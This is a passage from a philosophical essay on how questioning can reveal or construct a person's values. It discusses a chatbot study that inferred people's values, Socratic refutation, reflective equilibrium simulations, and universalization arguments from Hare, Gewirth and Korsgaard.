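An AI could instead infer someone's values and ask that person whether it inferred them correctly. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did this with 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, using interview tools called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). For about a month, participants chatted with a bot called Day about topics such as their jobs, families and lunches. Its instructions were to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which uses 57 items to measure 19 values. A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each person, using only their chats.

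On a six-point scale, the model's answers were within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, compared with 44% expected from random answers. When participants compared charts of their values made from each set of answers, without knowing which was which, 75% said the chart from their own answers was more like them. The other 25% preferred the model's version, sometimes for understandable reasons. One woman, for example, realised that she had misread some of the questions.

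The participants then read the model's reasoning, and some changed their minds about themselves. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model had given him a 2 because the subject never came up in the chats. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but he may also have given up a value because he read a fluent explanation that equated his silence with indifference. Yun and colleagues cite the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Others rejected the model's reasoning. One participant thought it was "super forced" to infer that he didn't care about wealth partly because he had mentioned a good cheap kebab.

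The study measures whether people recognise themselves in a description, which Yun and colleagues distinguish from whether the description is accurate. Agreeing with an account of one's values is also assent, and the man's change of mind shows that a persuasive account can produce the agreement that would seem to confirm it.

One participant scored herself 5 for caring about nature, but the model gave her 2. She thought this was fair in a way, because she did care about it but was "not doing much to contribute to the cause". Psychologists have long known that what people say is often a poor guide to what they do, and as Hall and colleagues recount, economists have often responded by trusting only what people buy. But her inaction doesn't settle whether she values nature. She might lack time or money, or she might on reflection think less of her habits and keep the value. A questioner can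 ask about such a mismatch. Neither the surveys nor the dialogues tracked what people did afterwards, so they can't show how often people's conduct differs from what they assented to.

### Uncovered or constructed?

On one reading of this evidence, people already have values, and questions reveal them with more or less error. The easy kidney cases fit this reading well, since people gave the same answer about 99% of the time over two weeks. The justifications in Wu's experiment that matched the original choice also fit it well.

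On the other reading, people construct their values when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Blair and colleagues designed their dialogue on this assumption, which they take from research by psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. The reversed survey answers are the most striking evidence for it. Hall and colleagues consider the view that an attitude isn't real if its owner doesn't notice its reversal, but they are reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also consider whether the survey failed to capture people's true attitudes, but the participants argued so convincingly for the reversed answers that this is hard to maintain. Saying that true attitudes are gut feelings doesn't help much either, because the reversed statements should then have felt wrong.

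Each reading is probably right about some questions. People seem to bring firm views to easy cases but make up their minds about hard ones when asked, sometimes more than once. The manager very likely had a view about taking bribes before anyone asked. She may never have decided what she owes a nephew who is good but not the best, in which case she has no finished view for the conversation to uncover. Since a questioner looks for conflicts, a fair number of the answers will be at least partly new.

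A constructed value can still be one that the person endorses, though some people would take its being constructed as an objection to the method. A value is reflectively endorsed if it would survive reflection, including on where it came from, even if it didn't exist before the conversation. People get many of their values from friends, books and arguments, and don't usually disown them when they remember the source. The manager might decide that someone else should handle applications from her relatives because she has just connected two resignations with an earlier appointment. She can look back on how she reached that rule and find nothing to regret.

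The person who argued for state surveillance did so because a slip of paper had moved, which is no reason to favour surveillance. Most people would presumably return to their first answer once they saw how the trick worked. But someone might say, "I know I was tricked, but listening to myself, I think I was right the second time." That would be an odd way to arrive at a value, though the person might still endorse it. Hall and colleagues showed everyone the slip at the end. However, the questions they describe asking were about whether people had noticed anything, not which of the two views they now held, so we don't know how many would have said this.

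Yun and colleagues also worry that a system could shape a person's sense of self by describing their values. If it records what someone says during a bad month and later presents this as a profile of their values, they may start acting to match the profile. One participant compared herself to the moon, of which an observer sees only one side. A questioner who treats that side as the whole person could make a temporary attitude last.

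### Checking for endorsement

A questioner can test whether a person is likely to endorse an answer without settling how much of it is new. The simplest check is to ask again after some days, in different words and without reminding the person of what they said. If the manager were undecided and answered as though tossing a coin, she would repeat her first answer on all three later occasions only one time in eight. Repetition isn't conclusive, since she may remember the earlier answer and want to seem consistent. A change doesn't show that the first answer was worthless, either. The questioner should ask what has changed, because "I spoke to the team" and "I don't know, I just feel differently" support different conclusions.

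Another check is to reverse the order of the questions, to rule out the kind of order effect that List described. For the manager, one conversation could begin with what promotions are for and another with what her sister did for her. The kidney studies don't show how common such effects are, because they shuffled the material to disguise the repeated cases and weren't designed to lead people through the same argument in opposite orders.

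The most demanding check is to show the person how the questioner obtained her answer, including which questions were asked, which were deliberately left out, and where a summary went further than her own words. She might learn that the assistant asked six questions about fairness to the team and none about her family. If she still stands by her decision, she does so knowing about the most likely source of distortion.

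The man who talked himself out of caring about national stability shows how this check can go wrong. An explanation of how an answer came about can itself persuade the person. Asking for the person's view both before and after the explanation would be safer. Yun and colleagues suggest that an AI should also give reasons against its own interpretation, say how uncertain it is, and link each claim to the passage of conversation it rests on, so that people can dispute it.

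If a person gives the same answer after two weeks, from either starting point and with the transcript in front of her, that is much better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection than a simple yes. She could still be wrong about the facts, and she might act differently when her sister calls. A manager who puts her family first could also pass all these checks, and the questioner would then have good reason to think she values her family most.

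## Does removing contradictions lead different people to the same values?

A manager who puts her family first and a colleague who puts merit first could both pass every check of whether they would endorse their values on reflection. If both kept answering questions until neither held contradictory beliefs, they might still disagree with each other. Vlastos thought Socrates, at least in the *Gorgias*, made an assumption that would rule this out.

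### The problem of the elenchus

Socrates shows only that Polus's answers conflict, yet at the end of their argument he asks whether he hasn't proved his own view true. Polus could resolve the conflict by taking back a premise instead of his thesis. Vlastos called this gap between showing a conflict and proving a view true "the problem of the elenchus".

According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, he solved it by crediting Socrates with two assumptions:

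- A: Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- B: Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

If one of Socrates' moral beliefs were false, then by A he would also hold true beliefs that entail its negation. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which contradicts B. So all his moral beliefs must be true, including the premises he shares with Polus. If Polus takes back one of those premises to save his thesis, then by A he still has other beliefs from which Socrates can argue against the thesis again.

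A applies to everyone, so anyone with fully consistent moral beliefs would have only true ones. Since true beliefs never contradict one another, enough questioning would make the manager's and her colleague's values compatible, whatever they gave up on the way. One of them might still have an opinion on something the other had never considered. Of the 81 end points that looked consistent for the manager, any that included a false moral belief would contain another, undetected conflict.

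This includes the one in which she accepts nepotism. If nepotism is wrong, A implies that she has other beliefs that entail that it's wrong, which the questioner hasn't found yet. A is therefore very hard to test, because its defenders can always say that the questioner stopped too soon.

Vlastos thought Socrates believed A because it had held up in all his conversations. The philosopher Richard Kraut replied that it would be astonishing and arrogant of Socrates to believe A, because he has a finite number of arguments and can't be sure of having another one each time somebody rejects a premise. Kraut also denied that there was a problem to solve. Every argument has premises that nobody has argued for, and he thought Socrates was entitled to rely on ones that were plausible in themselves. This may be a good defence of Socrates' proofs, but it gives no reason to expect agreement, because a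 premise that Socrates finds compelling may not convince the manager.

Vlastos then conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for A. He thought Plato soon realised that past conversations could never justify A, and later found a new basis for the elenchus in the *Meno*, where Socrates says that learning is recollection of what the soul already knows. Someone who believed this would have good reason to expect everybody to recollect the same truths. Without the theory of recollection, A needs some other support.

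*The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) also explains a logical difficulty. Suppose a person has a false belief and just one true belief that entails its negation. She doesn't know which is which, and she can give up either. If she gives up the true one, she may be left with a consistent set of beliefs that includes a false one, which A rules out. A can therefore be right only if people cannot give up certain true beliefs. B doesn't help, since Socrates could only have found out that his beliefs were consistent by using the elenchus.

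Potter considers whether a person could protect their true beliefs by refusing to drop any belief shared by someone who had not yet rejected any true ones. He concludes that no such person exists, because we have all been acquiring and rejecting beliefs for as long as we have been able to reason.

### Three responses to Vlastos

Vlastos's article inspired Davidson, who thinks Plato tried other methods, lost faith in them and eventually returned to something like the elenchus, hoping "to arrive at truth by way of consistency".

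His defence depends on what it is to have a belief. We work out what people believe by connecting what they say with what usually prompts them to say it. If we thought a man was wrong in nearly everything he said about dogs, we would have no reason to think he was talking about dogs. So most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and a false belief will tend to conflict with some of the true ones.

This is more plausible than A, but also weaker. Most of the manager's beliefs about her firm, her family and her work could be true without any of them implying that she should pass over her nephew. To have opinions about promotions, she has to know roughly what a promotion is, but not who deserves one. The argument also works best for things like dogs, where it is fairly clear what prompts people's beliefs, whereas people who disagree about nepotism may have seen all the same appointments.

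Hugh Benson avoids the problem by interpreting the elenchus more modestly, as a test of whether people know what they claim to know. If knowing about a subject requires consistent beliefs about it, then exposing a contradiction is enough to show that someone lacks knowledge, and Socrates doesn't have to say which belief is false. On this view, the manager and her colleague might both discover that they don't know what a fair promotion is, but we would have no reason to expect them to reach the same answer afterwards.

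Gentzler, in *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, objects that this doesn't fit what Socrates does. In the *Hippias Major*, he and the sophist Hippias try to define "the fine". After refuting Hippias, Socrates proposes definitions of his own, which would be pointless if he only wanted to expose Hippias' ignorance. They consider whether the fine is what is seemly, but seemly things only appear fine. They then try the useful, but things can be useful for bad ends, so they change it to what is useful for good. With each new definition, they keep what was right about the last one and try to fix what was wrong with it.

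Gentzler is convincing about Socrates' intentions. But Socrates and Hippias never find a definition that satisfies them, and even if they had, two other people might have settled on a different one.

Gocer (1994) gives a third response in the dissertation *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos*. She argues that Vlastos overrates the elenchus in the *Gorgias*, because Socrates also holds religious beliefs there that he never tests by questioning. She also thinks Socrates cheats to win people over. If so, their agreement may show his skill in debate more than any truth they already believed.

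### Testing the theories on Polus and Callicles

Polus looks like excellent evidence for A. He seems to have believed all along that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and admitting this was enough to refute him.

But when Socrates argued that the more shameful act must involve more evil, he never asked who suffers the evil. Polus could reasonably think that murder is shameful because of what it does to the victim and the city. It wouldn't follow that murder is bad for the murderer, which Socrates must establish to show that Archelaus is wretched. Polus could reject that step and keep all his sincere beliefs. This gap in the argument fits Gocer's complaint, although Socrates may not have noticed it.

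Callicles rejects an earlier premise, that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. He says this is true only by convention, and that by nature suffering wrong is more shameful. If he means this, he has removed the contradiction that defeated Polus and is further from Socrates than Polus was. The manager makes the same kind of repair when she gives up merit.

Socrates then challenges Callicles' claim that pleasure and the good are the same, and gets him to concede that some pleasures are better than others. A defender of A can fairly point out that Socrates found a second conflict when he needed one. But from about this point Callicles stops answering sincerely, so Socrates reaches his later conclusions without Callicles' real agreement. Vlastos's main evidence for A is Socrates' earlier prediction that Callicles would be at odds with himself, and the dialogue ends without confirming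 it.

By his own standard, Socrates needed Callicles to agree with him. In a passage Potter quotes, he tells Callicles that if they agree, they will at last have reached the truth. They don't agree, and Callicles may have withdrawn because he felt the conflict in his views and didn't want to admit it, or because he was tired of the conversation. This isn't much of a problem for Benson's account, since Callicles has still contradicted himself and so doesn't know what he claimed to know. But we can't tell from the *Gorgias* whether he and Socrates would ever have agreed.

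### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In the 1990s the moral philosopher Michael Smith made a similar claim about desires. He holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and their desires would fit together as well as possible. Smith thinks all such people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him as saying that moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, requires rational inquirers to converge on a common moral view.

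Smith would expect the manager and her colleague, if both were fully rational, to agree about whether someone in the manager's position should promote her nephew. He doesn't expect everyone to order the same lunch, because people's tastes are part of their circumstances.

He supports this with the history of debates over slavery, workers' rights and the position of women, in which argument helped end disagreements that had once seemed permanent. These examples are encouraging, but the changes also took wars, strikes and elections. The people who lost power may not have changed their minds, and the next generation grew up with different starting points.

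Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula is the standard counterexample. He is an imagined version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has the facts right, reasons without error and has no other desire that his cruelty frustrates, so a questioner who relied on his answers would find no contradictions in them.

Sharon Street defends the view that people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. She accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people and would not be making a mistake. The rest of us would still have every reason to stop him, given what we value.

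Many philosophers find this conclusion so repugnant that they reject the theory. Followers of Kant say that such a person is impossible, because anyone who values anything is already committed to respecting others. Their argument depends on universal rules. Smith instead discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich regardless of the harm to others. Smith accuses him of intellectual arrogance, because nearly everyone disagrees with him and he can't explain why his judgement should count for more than theirs. This would trouble someone who cared whether his reasons stood up to other people's objections, but Caligula may not care, and he can keep torturing people while accepting that everyone else disagrees.

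Moral realists can accept that Caligula is coherent and still say that he is wrong. Street asks how they know that they aren't the ones who are wrong. If many coherent sets of values are possible and at most one is true, believing that ours is the true one seems like believing that we have won a lottery. One answer is that we know each lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but have no comparable reason to think that cruelty and kindness are equally likely to be right. That seems fair, though Caligula could give the same answer in defence of cruelty.

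Street also argues that these strange characters seem less paradoxical once we imagine them in detail. Derek Parfit gives the related example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he arranged for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. So someone may be consistent whenever we question him and still be in conflict with himself over the week. A questioner could discover this by asking him again on a Tuesday.

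Caligula has no such conflict, because he wants the same thing every day. Parfit's own objection to Street was more general. According to Katzke, he argued that her theory leads to nihilism, the view that nothing really matters. Street would answer that things matter because people value them, and neither side has persuaded the other.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone who questions people about their values. Street and the realists agree that Caligula could answer every question without contradicting himself, but disagree about whether he would then be mistaken. If he is possible, removing contradictions doesn't lead everyone to the same values, whether or not he is mistaken.

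The manager is very different from Caligula. She loves her nephew, and most people would think less of her if she didn't. She also cares about her team, her reputation and the work itself, so a questioner has much more to ask her about. Gibbard made Caligula coherent by giving him one overriding aim, but real people have dozens of conflicting aims.

But when the questioner asked whether she minded that the team would do worse, she said that she did and that the loss was worth it. She has ranked two things she cares about, which isn't a contradiction. Further questions can make her see the loss more clearly, and perhaps she will change her mind. The questioner would need another premise to show that she must, such as that her nephew's interests count for no more than her colleague's, and she denies that premise.

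### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium requires more of her than consistency, since her principles also have to explain her judgements. The political philosopher John Rawls named the method in 1971. It resembles what Socrates and Hippias did when they kept revising their definition of the fine.

Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose. The manager's judgement about her own nephew fails this test, since promoting him would please her sister. Her judgement about another manager's nephew might pass. If she objects to that promotion, she has a considered judgement that conflicts with her plan.

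According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, a narrow equilibrium matches principles to a person's initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. The manager could reach one quite quickly by adopting the principle that the best performer gets the post unless a close relative needs it, which would state more neatly what she already thought.

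To reach a wide equilibrium, she must consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and be willing to give up any of her judgements. She must also consider background theories about people and society. She might look at what happens to teams when managers promote their relatives, or at how family loyalty affects people's estimates of ability. She might also consider what rule she would choose if she didn't know whether she would be the aunt, the nephew or the colleague.

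The philosopher Norman Daniels added that the background theories must have some support of their own. Suppose the manager believes that firms run on family trust, but only because she already thinks she should promote her nephew. The theory then adds nothing to her case for promoting him. Evidence that firms with related managers keep their staff longer would give the theory independent support, and the theory might then count in her favour.

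So the wide version can correct errors that the elenchus would leave uncorrected. It can give the manager facts and arguments she would never have thought of, and her colleague may consider the same ones, which ought to bring them closer together. But it also lets people make much larger changes. As the philosopher Michael DePaul points out, someone might read Marx or Nietzsche and be convinced by a whole new view of the world, and two people who agreed at the start might each be convinced by a different one.

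Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection could affect where they ended up. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to find the point where they diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. If both are content with every step, he thinks we should accept that more than one view can be justified. This is reasonable, but it means we can't expect the method alone to produce agreement.

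Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends the wide method to developers aligning large language models with human values. He suggests that we can compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. This would eliminate some equilibria, but "look after your own family first" is a simple principle that covers many cases, and no experiment has refuted it. The comparison may be better at eliminating muddled views than at choosing between the manager's values and her colleague's.

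Wide reflection is also an ideal that nobody reaches, since there are always more principles and arguments to consider. Even experts who have considered many of them can still be swayed by influences they would reject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects. Someone who knows about such effects can try to compensate, but we can't assume this will work.

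### What happens in simulations

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people who use this method would end up agreeing, mostly without defining it precisely. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) investigated the question with a computer model developed by Beisbart, Betz and Brun.

Each simulated reasoner considers seven sentences and can accept, reject or take no view on each. Five to eight arguments connect the sentences, so that accepting some of them commits the reasoner to accepting or rejecting others. The reasoner has a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, which is a smaller set of sentences meant to account for them. A score measures how good the combination is:

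Z = 0.55 × A + 0.35 × S + 0.10 × F

Account (A) measures how well the commitments match what follows from the theory. Systematicity (S) is higher when a theory with few sentences implies many others. Faithfulness (F) measures how close the commitments are to the reasoner's initial commitments. The reasoner improves the theory, then the commitments, and repeats until no further change raises the score. The reasoner reaches a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies exactly the reasoner's commitments.

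Freivogel illustrates this with a reasoner who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and that a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. The first two judgements follow from a simple principle, that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, but the third contradicts it. The reasoner adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Someone who cared less about having a simple theory might have kept all three judgements.

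The main experiment used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. For each set, Freivogel created two reasoners that differed only in their random starting commitments. Both had the same sentences, arguments and weights in the formula. So the experiment tested whether people with different opinions converge when they agree completely about what follows from what and about what makes a theory good.

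Of the 26,000 reasoners, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of these could reach only one. The others could reach more than one from the same starting point, because the program chose at random when two adjustments scored equally well. In 2,444 pairs, both reasoners had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (about 27%) they had the same one. Freivogel considers this rate respectable for randomly generated views and expects it would be lower with more than two reasoners.

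People can also agree without having identical views, if nothing one accepts conflicts with what the other accepts. Among all pairs of full equilibria, the share that were compatible in this sense rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But a reasoner whose starting commitments contradicted one another counted as incompatible with everyone, so part of the rise may have come simply from reasoners no longer contradicting themselves.

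Reflection also drove apart 17% of the pairs that started out compatible. In these cases, any theory that covered both reasoners' commitments was too unwieldy to score well, so each reasoner chose a neater theory that conflicted with the other's. Similarly, the manager and her colleague might both be content with a vague mixture of merit and loyalty, but choose conflicting principles when a questioner asks each of them to state one.

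The agreement depended a lot on systematicity, the preference for simple theories with wide scope. When Freivogel raised the weight on systematicity to 0.55 and lowered the weight on account, 34% of the relevant pairs reached the same equilibrium and 57% of end points were compatible. When he lowered the weight on systematicity to 0.10 and gave much more weight to the starting commitments, the figures fell to 15% and 23%. Every reasoner who reached a full equilibrium was consistent under all of these settings, so consistency alone can't explain why some settings produced much more agreement than others.

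In a second experiment, Freivogel tested how far apart reasoners could end up if they started from every possible position. There are three options for each of the seven sentences, so leaving out the reasoner with no commitments gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points. He tried them all on 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only 22 different equilibria. This large reduction counts against critics who say the method lets people justify whatever they started with.

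The method eliminated many combinations of views, but in all 30 cases, each of the seven sentences was still accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. If one of the sentences had been "Managers may favour their relatives", some reasoners would have endorsed it and others rejected it, each in a position that no other could beat given that reasoner's starting commitments.

The model is too simple to predict how often real people would agree. Its sentences have no content, so the experiment leaves out anything that might draw people towards kindness or fairness. A realistic moral problem could easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which would create far more ways to disagree. Real people also dispute which arguments are valid and how much simplicity matters. But the simulated reasoners never talk to each other or learn that they disagree, and either might have led them to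 reconsider.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter got less encouraging results from a different model. Their ten reasoners consider one case at a time, each made up of five yes-or-no features. A reasoner's rule has a central example and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. There are 4 × 2⁵ = 128 non-trivial rules, so two reasoners picking at random would have less than a 1% chance of picking the same one.

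When the ten reasoners had little in common at the start, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Giving them all the same starting rule helped, but they still tended to drift apart. They diverged more when they had more intuitions about cases, because each intuition might force a reasoner to change its rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter got the group to agree fairly reliably only when its members also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts and ranked the features of a case in the same way.

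They also tested whether agreement was more likely when intuitions followed a pattern, for example if everyone sensed that an appointment was unacceptable whenever it had a certain feature. Such a pattern made agreement more likely when the reasoners had few intuitions, but not when they had many.

The two models differ too much for a direct comparison. Freivogel's reasoners can see all the sentences at once and revise any of them, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's can't reopen a case they have decided. But in both models, reasoners who applied the method correctly often ended up disagreeing, even though they had far more in common than the manager and her colleague probably do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities that reach a shared equilibrium do so partly because their members talk to one another.

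## Can a person's own commitments oblige them to accept norms that protect others?

The manager who puts family first, and who thinks the loss to her team is worth it, has not contradicted herself. But so far she has only said what she should do. The questioner can still ask what she thinks of other managers doing the same, including one who passes her over for his own nephew. This is the universalization test, which involves asking whether a person can accept the same rule for everyone, including when it disadvantages them.

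The philosophers R. M. Hare, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard each argued that questions about other people's positions can lead someone from her own concerns to norms that cover everyone. If any of them is right, a questioner could get the manager to protect her colleague without the colleague saying anything.

### A creditor who is also a debtor

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare gives an example in which A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors imprison debtors who don't pay. B wants to imprison A, and Hare asks whether B can say that he ought to.

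1. B says, "I ought to have A jailed, because he won't pay me what he owes."
2. A moral "ought" applies to everyone in the same position. So anyone in B's position ought to have their debtor jailed.
3. C is in the same position towards B, so C ought to have B jailed.
4. Someone who sincerely says that a thing ought to happen is prescribing it. So B must accept "Let C have me jailed."
5. B can't accept that, so he has to withdraw what he said in step 1.

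The questioner needs B to accept the opening judgement and the claim that the two debts are alike, and then asks whether he also accepts his own imprisonment. The argument works only if he says no. Steps 2 and 4 are claims about what "ought" means, and Hare thought B had accepted them by using the word morally. Hare called offences against step 2 "logical, not moral", and said that no substantive moral principle follows from it alone. B loses the argument because he doesn't want to go to prison. The argument applies even if B owes nobody money, since the questioner can ask him to imagine that he does.

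B can escape at step 1 by saying that he is going to jail A without claiming that he ought to. That leaves nothing to universalize, but he also gives up any moral complaint if C jails him. Or he can deny that the cases are alike, perhaps because A gambled the money away while B was unlucky. This is a fair reply if B would also let C jail him if B had been the gambler.

He could also weaken his claim from "I ought to" to "I may". Then he only has to accept that C may jail him, and people often accept that others may do things they would hate. A shopkeeper can think that a rival is entitled to open next door and still hope that he won't.

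Suppose the manager says that she ought to promote her nephew over a colleague because family comes first. Hare would ask whether she accepts that rule now, speaking as herself, for a case in which she has the colleague's position and wishes. This is different from asking how she would feel in the colleague's place. She would be angry, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the nephew would be angry too if he lost, and any rule for filling one post disappoints somebody.

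She might tailor the rule to cover only managers whose sisters paid for their studies. This rule contains no names, so it is universal in form even if she is the only person it fits. But the test still applies, because she must also accept the rule in an imagined case where a different manager, whose sister paid for his studies, passes her over.

If her honest answer is no, she has to stop saying that she ought to promote her nephew. I expect many people would answer no, and this may be the most useful single question to ask her. But she might say, "I'd be hurt, but I'd understand. He has a family too."

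### The fanatic

Hare used the word "fanatic" for a person who holds to a principle like this however much it harms them or anyone else. His example is a Nazi who thinks that Jews should be killed, and who says that he should be killed too if he turns out to be one. Unlike ideally coherent Caligula, who never has to claim that his cruelty is right, the fanatic does claim this, and he accepts every step of Hare's argument without giving up his principle.

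Hare admitted that his argument couldn't refute such a person, but he thought real fanatics were rare, because most people who support a persecution would recoil if they properly imagined being its victims. That is plausible for murder but much less so for a promotion, where the manager has to accept only a disappointment.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that nobody fully knows what it is like to be in someone else's position unless they now want, as strongly as that person does, to have that person's wishes satisfied if they were in that position. If the manager fully grasped the colleague's disappointment, she would acquire an equally strong wish not to be passed over if she were in the colleague's place. She would then have to weigh everybody's wishes as if they were her own, which leads to a form of utilitarianism.

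A person can know what someone else wants and still refuse to want it for herself in their place. She may know exactly how badly a drunk friend wants to drive home, yet want somebody to take her own keys if she is ever the drunk one. If that is possible, the fanatic can also know what his victims want without wanting it for himself in their place.

### From acting to having rights

Hare's test depends on what the person happens to want, and Gewirth wanted an argument that didn't. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he distinguished two kinds of argument from a person's own point of view. "Dialectically contingent" arguments start from beliefs, interests or ideals that vary from person to person, while "dialectically necessary" arguments start only from judgements that every agent has to make simply because they act.

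Questioning the manager about merit is contingent in this sense because it relies on a merit rule that she held and could drop. Gewirth's argument is meant to start from beliefs that nobody can give up, which Potter found missing from the elenchus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* outlines the argument, and the legal theorist Stuart Toddington quotes Gewirth's own three-stage summary. The steps below break the argument down further and put it in the agent's words.

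1. I act for a purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good, at least by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
4. I therefore have a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has the same right.

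Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each of us to respect the freedom and well-being of the people our actions affect as well as our own.

A questioner could ask the manager to agree to each step, but Gewirth's argument doesn't depend on her agreement. Socrates would have had to keep talking to her until she agreed. She accepts Gewirth's first step by doing anything on purpose, even answering the question, so Gewirth says that if she rejects a later step, she contradicts something she can't avoid accepting.

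The first three steps are fairly safe. Whatever the manager wants, she has to be alive and able to make decisions to pursue it. Some critics have attacked the fifth step, arguing that she could claim her rights because she is unusually intelligent, in which case less intelligent people wouldn't share them. Gewirth answers that she would still need freedom and well-being if she were less intelligent, so she would still have to claim the right. This is a good answer, provided that needing freedom and well-being was enough to make her claim the right in the first place.

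That is the fourth step, and the most often disputed. The philosopher E. M. Adams objected that Gewirth doesn't analyze "necessary good" and "right" in a way that makes the first entail the second. A chess player may need her queen to win, and she will defend it, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. The manager could likewise say that she needs her freedom and will fight for it, without claiming that anyone else ought to do anything.

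Gewirth replies that if a person denies that others ought to leave her freedom alone, she accepts that they may take it, and she can't accept this about something she must have. But "they may take it" could mean either that she doesn't mind if they take it or that they have no duty not to. Only the first conflicts with her needing freedom. A chess player can mind very much what her opponent does without thinking he has a duty not to do it.

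Beyleveld (1991) defended Gewirth's argument at book length. He reconstructed it, classified the criticisms it had received, and concluded that the resistance came from misunderstanding its method and logic. In his later restatement, the agent first accepts that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency against interference. This is easier to accept than step 4, but it places a demand only on her, and he needs a further step to derive a demand on anyone else.

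I think the argument fails as a proof but works quite well as a line of questioning. Few people talk about their own freedom the way the chess player talks about her queen. If the manager has ever said of an employer or an official, "They had no right to do that to me," she has asserted step 4 for herself, and the questioner can ask what gives her that right and who else has it. But this makes the argument contingent again, because it depends on something she happened to say.

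Even then, it may not settle the question of the promotion. A right to freedom and well-being clearly forbids her to threaten the colleague. It may also entitle the colleague to a fair hearing for a senior post, depending on how broadly one defines well-being.

### "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures published as a book in 1996, begins with the person who asks why she should be moral at all. Korsgaard says this person wants an account of rightness that she can accept without losing her moral conviction, and isn't making a misguided request for proof that morality benefits her. A conviction that survives such an account is close to a reflectively endorsed value.

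Korsgaard doubts that consistency alone can take anyone from their own rights to other people's. Consistency can force me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are for me, but it can't make your desires reasons for me. An egoist who is harming you could reply, "I'd hate it if you did this to me, and I'd have every reason to resist, just as you do now, but your reasons aren't reasons for me."

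Her own argument tries to show that reasons don't belong to people in this way.

1. I act for reasons, and I get them from how I see myself, for instance as an aunt or a manager.
2. Those roles give me reasons only because I am a human being who needs reasons to live by. So I must value my own humanity.
3. Someone I am hurting asks how I would like it. I realise that I would resent it, and would think that the person hurting me had a reason to stop.
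4. That reason would come from my being a person, and not from my being me.
5. The one I am hurting is a person too, so I have a reason to stop.

Korsgaard takes the question from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. As she explains his view, the question gets people to see themselves as one person among others who are equally real. It appeals to a Socratic questioner because the third step brings out a commitment the person may never have stated. The manager could dislike being passed over simply because she wanted the post, but to resent it she has to think that somebody treated her wrongly.

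The egoist may still refuse the last step, admitting his resentment but saying that it gives reasons only to him. Korsgaard answers that reasons are "public in their very essence". She compares a private reason to a language that only one person could understand, an idea Wittgenstein argued against. When someone tells me to stop, she argues, I can't hear the words as mere noise, and if I understand them as a reason, I already give them some weight.

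Many philosophers think this is the weakest part of the argument, and I agree. Even if reasons have to be public in the sense that other people can understand them, it doesn't follow that other people have to act on them. A chess player who understands her opponent's plan, for example, uses that understanding to block it.

Suppose Korsgaard is right anyway. The manager then has a reason to care about the colleague's career, but she has the same kind of reason to care about her nephew's, and she can't tell from the argument which counts for more.

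### Universal in form or acceptable to others

All three arguments require agreement only from the person being questioned. The norm "Every manager may favour relatives" names nobody and applies to everyone, and it passes Hare's test if the manager would accept losing out under it. A colleague with no relatives in management may still reject it, so a norm can be universal in form without being shared.

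A shared norm needn't be meant for everyone, either. The team might agree to fill this post by length of service without thinking that any other firm should do so.

The manager may also be wrong about what the colleague wants. She imagines losing a higher salary and decides that she could bear it, but perhaps the colleague would mind more having spent a year training the nephew. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas demanded that the people affected by a norm actually discuss it, for reasons like this.

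### Choosing without knowing one's position

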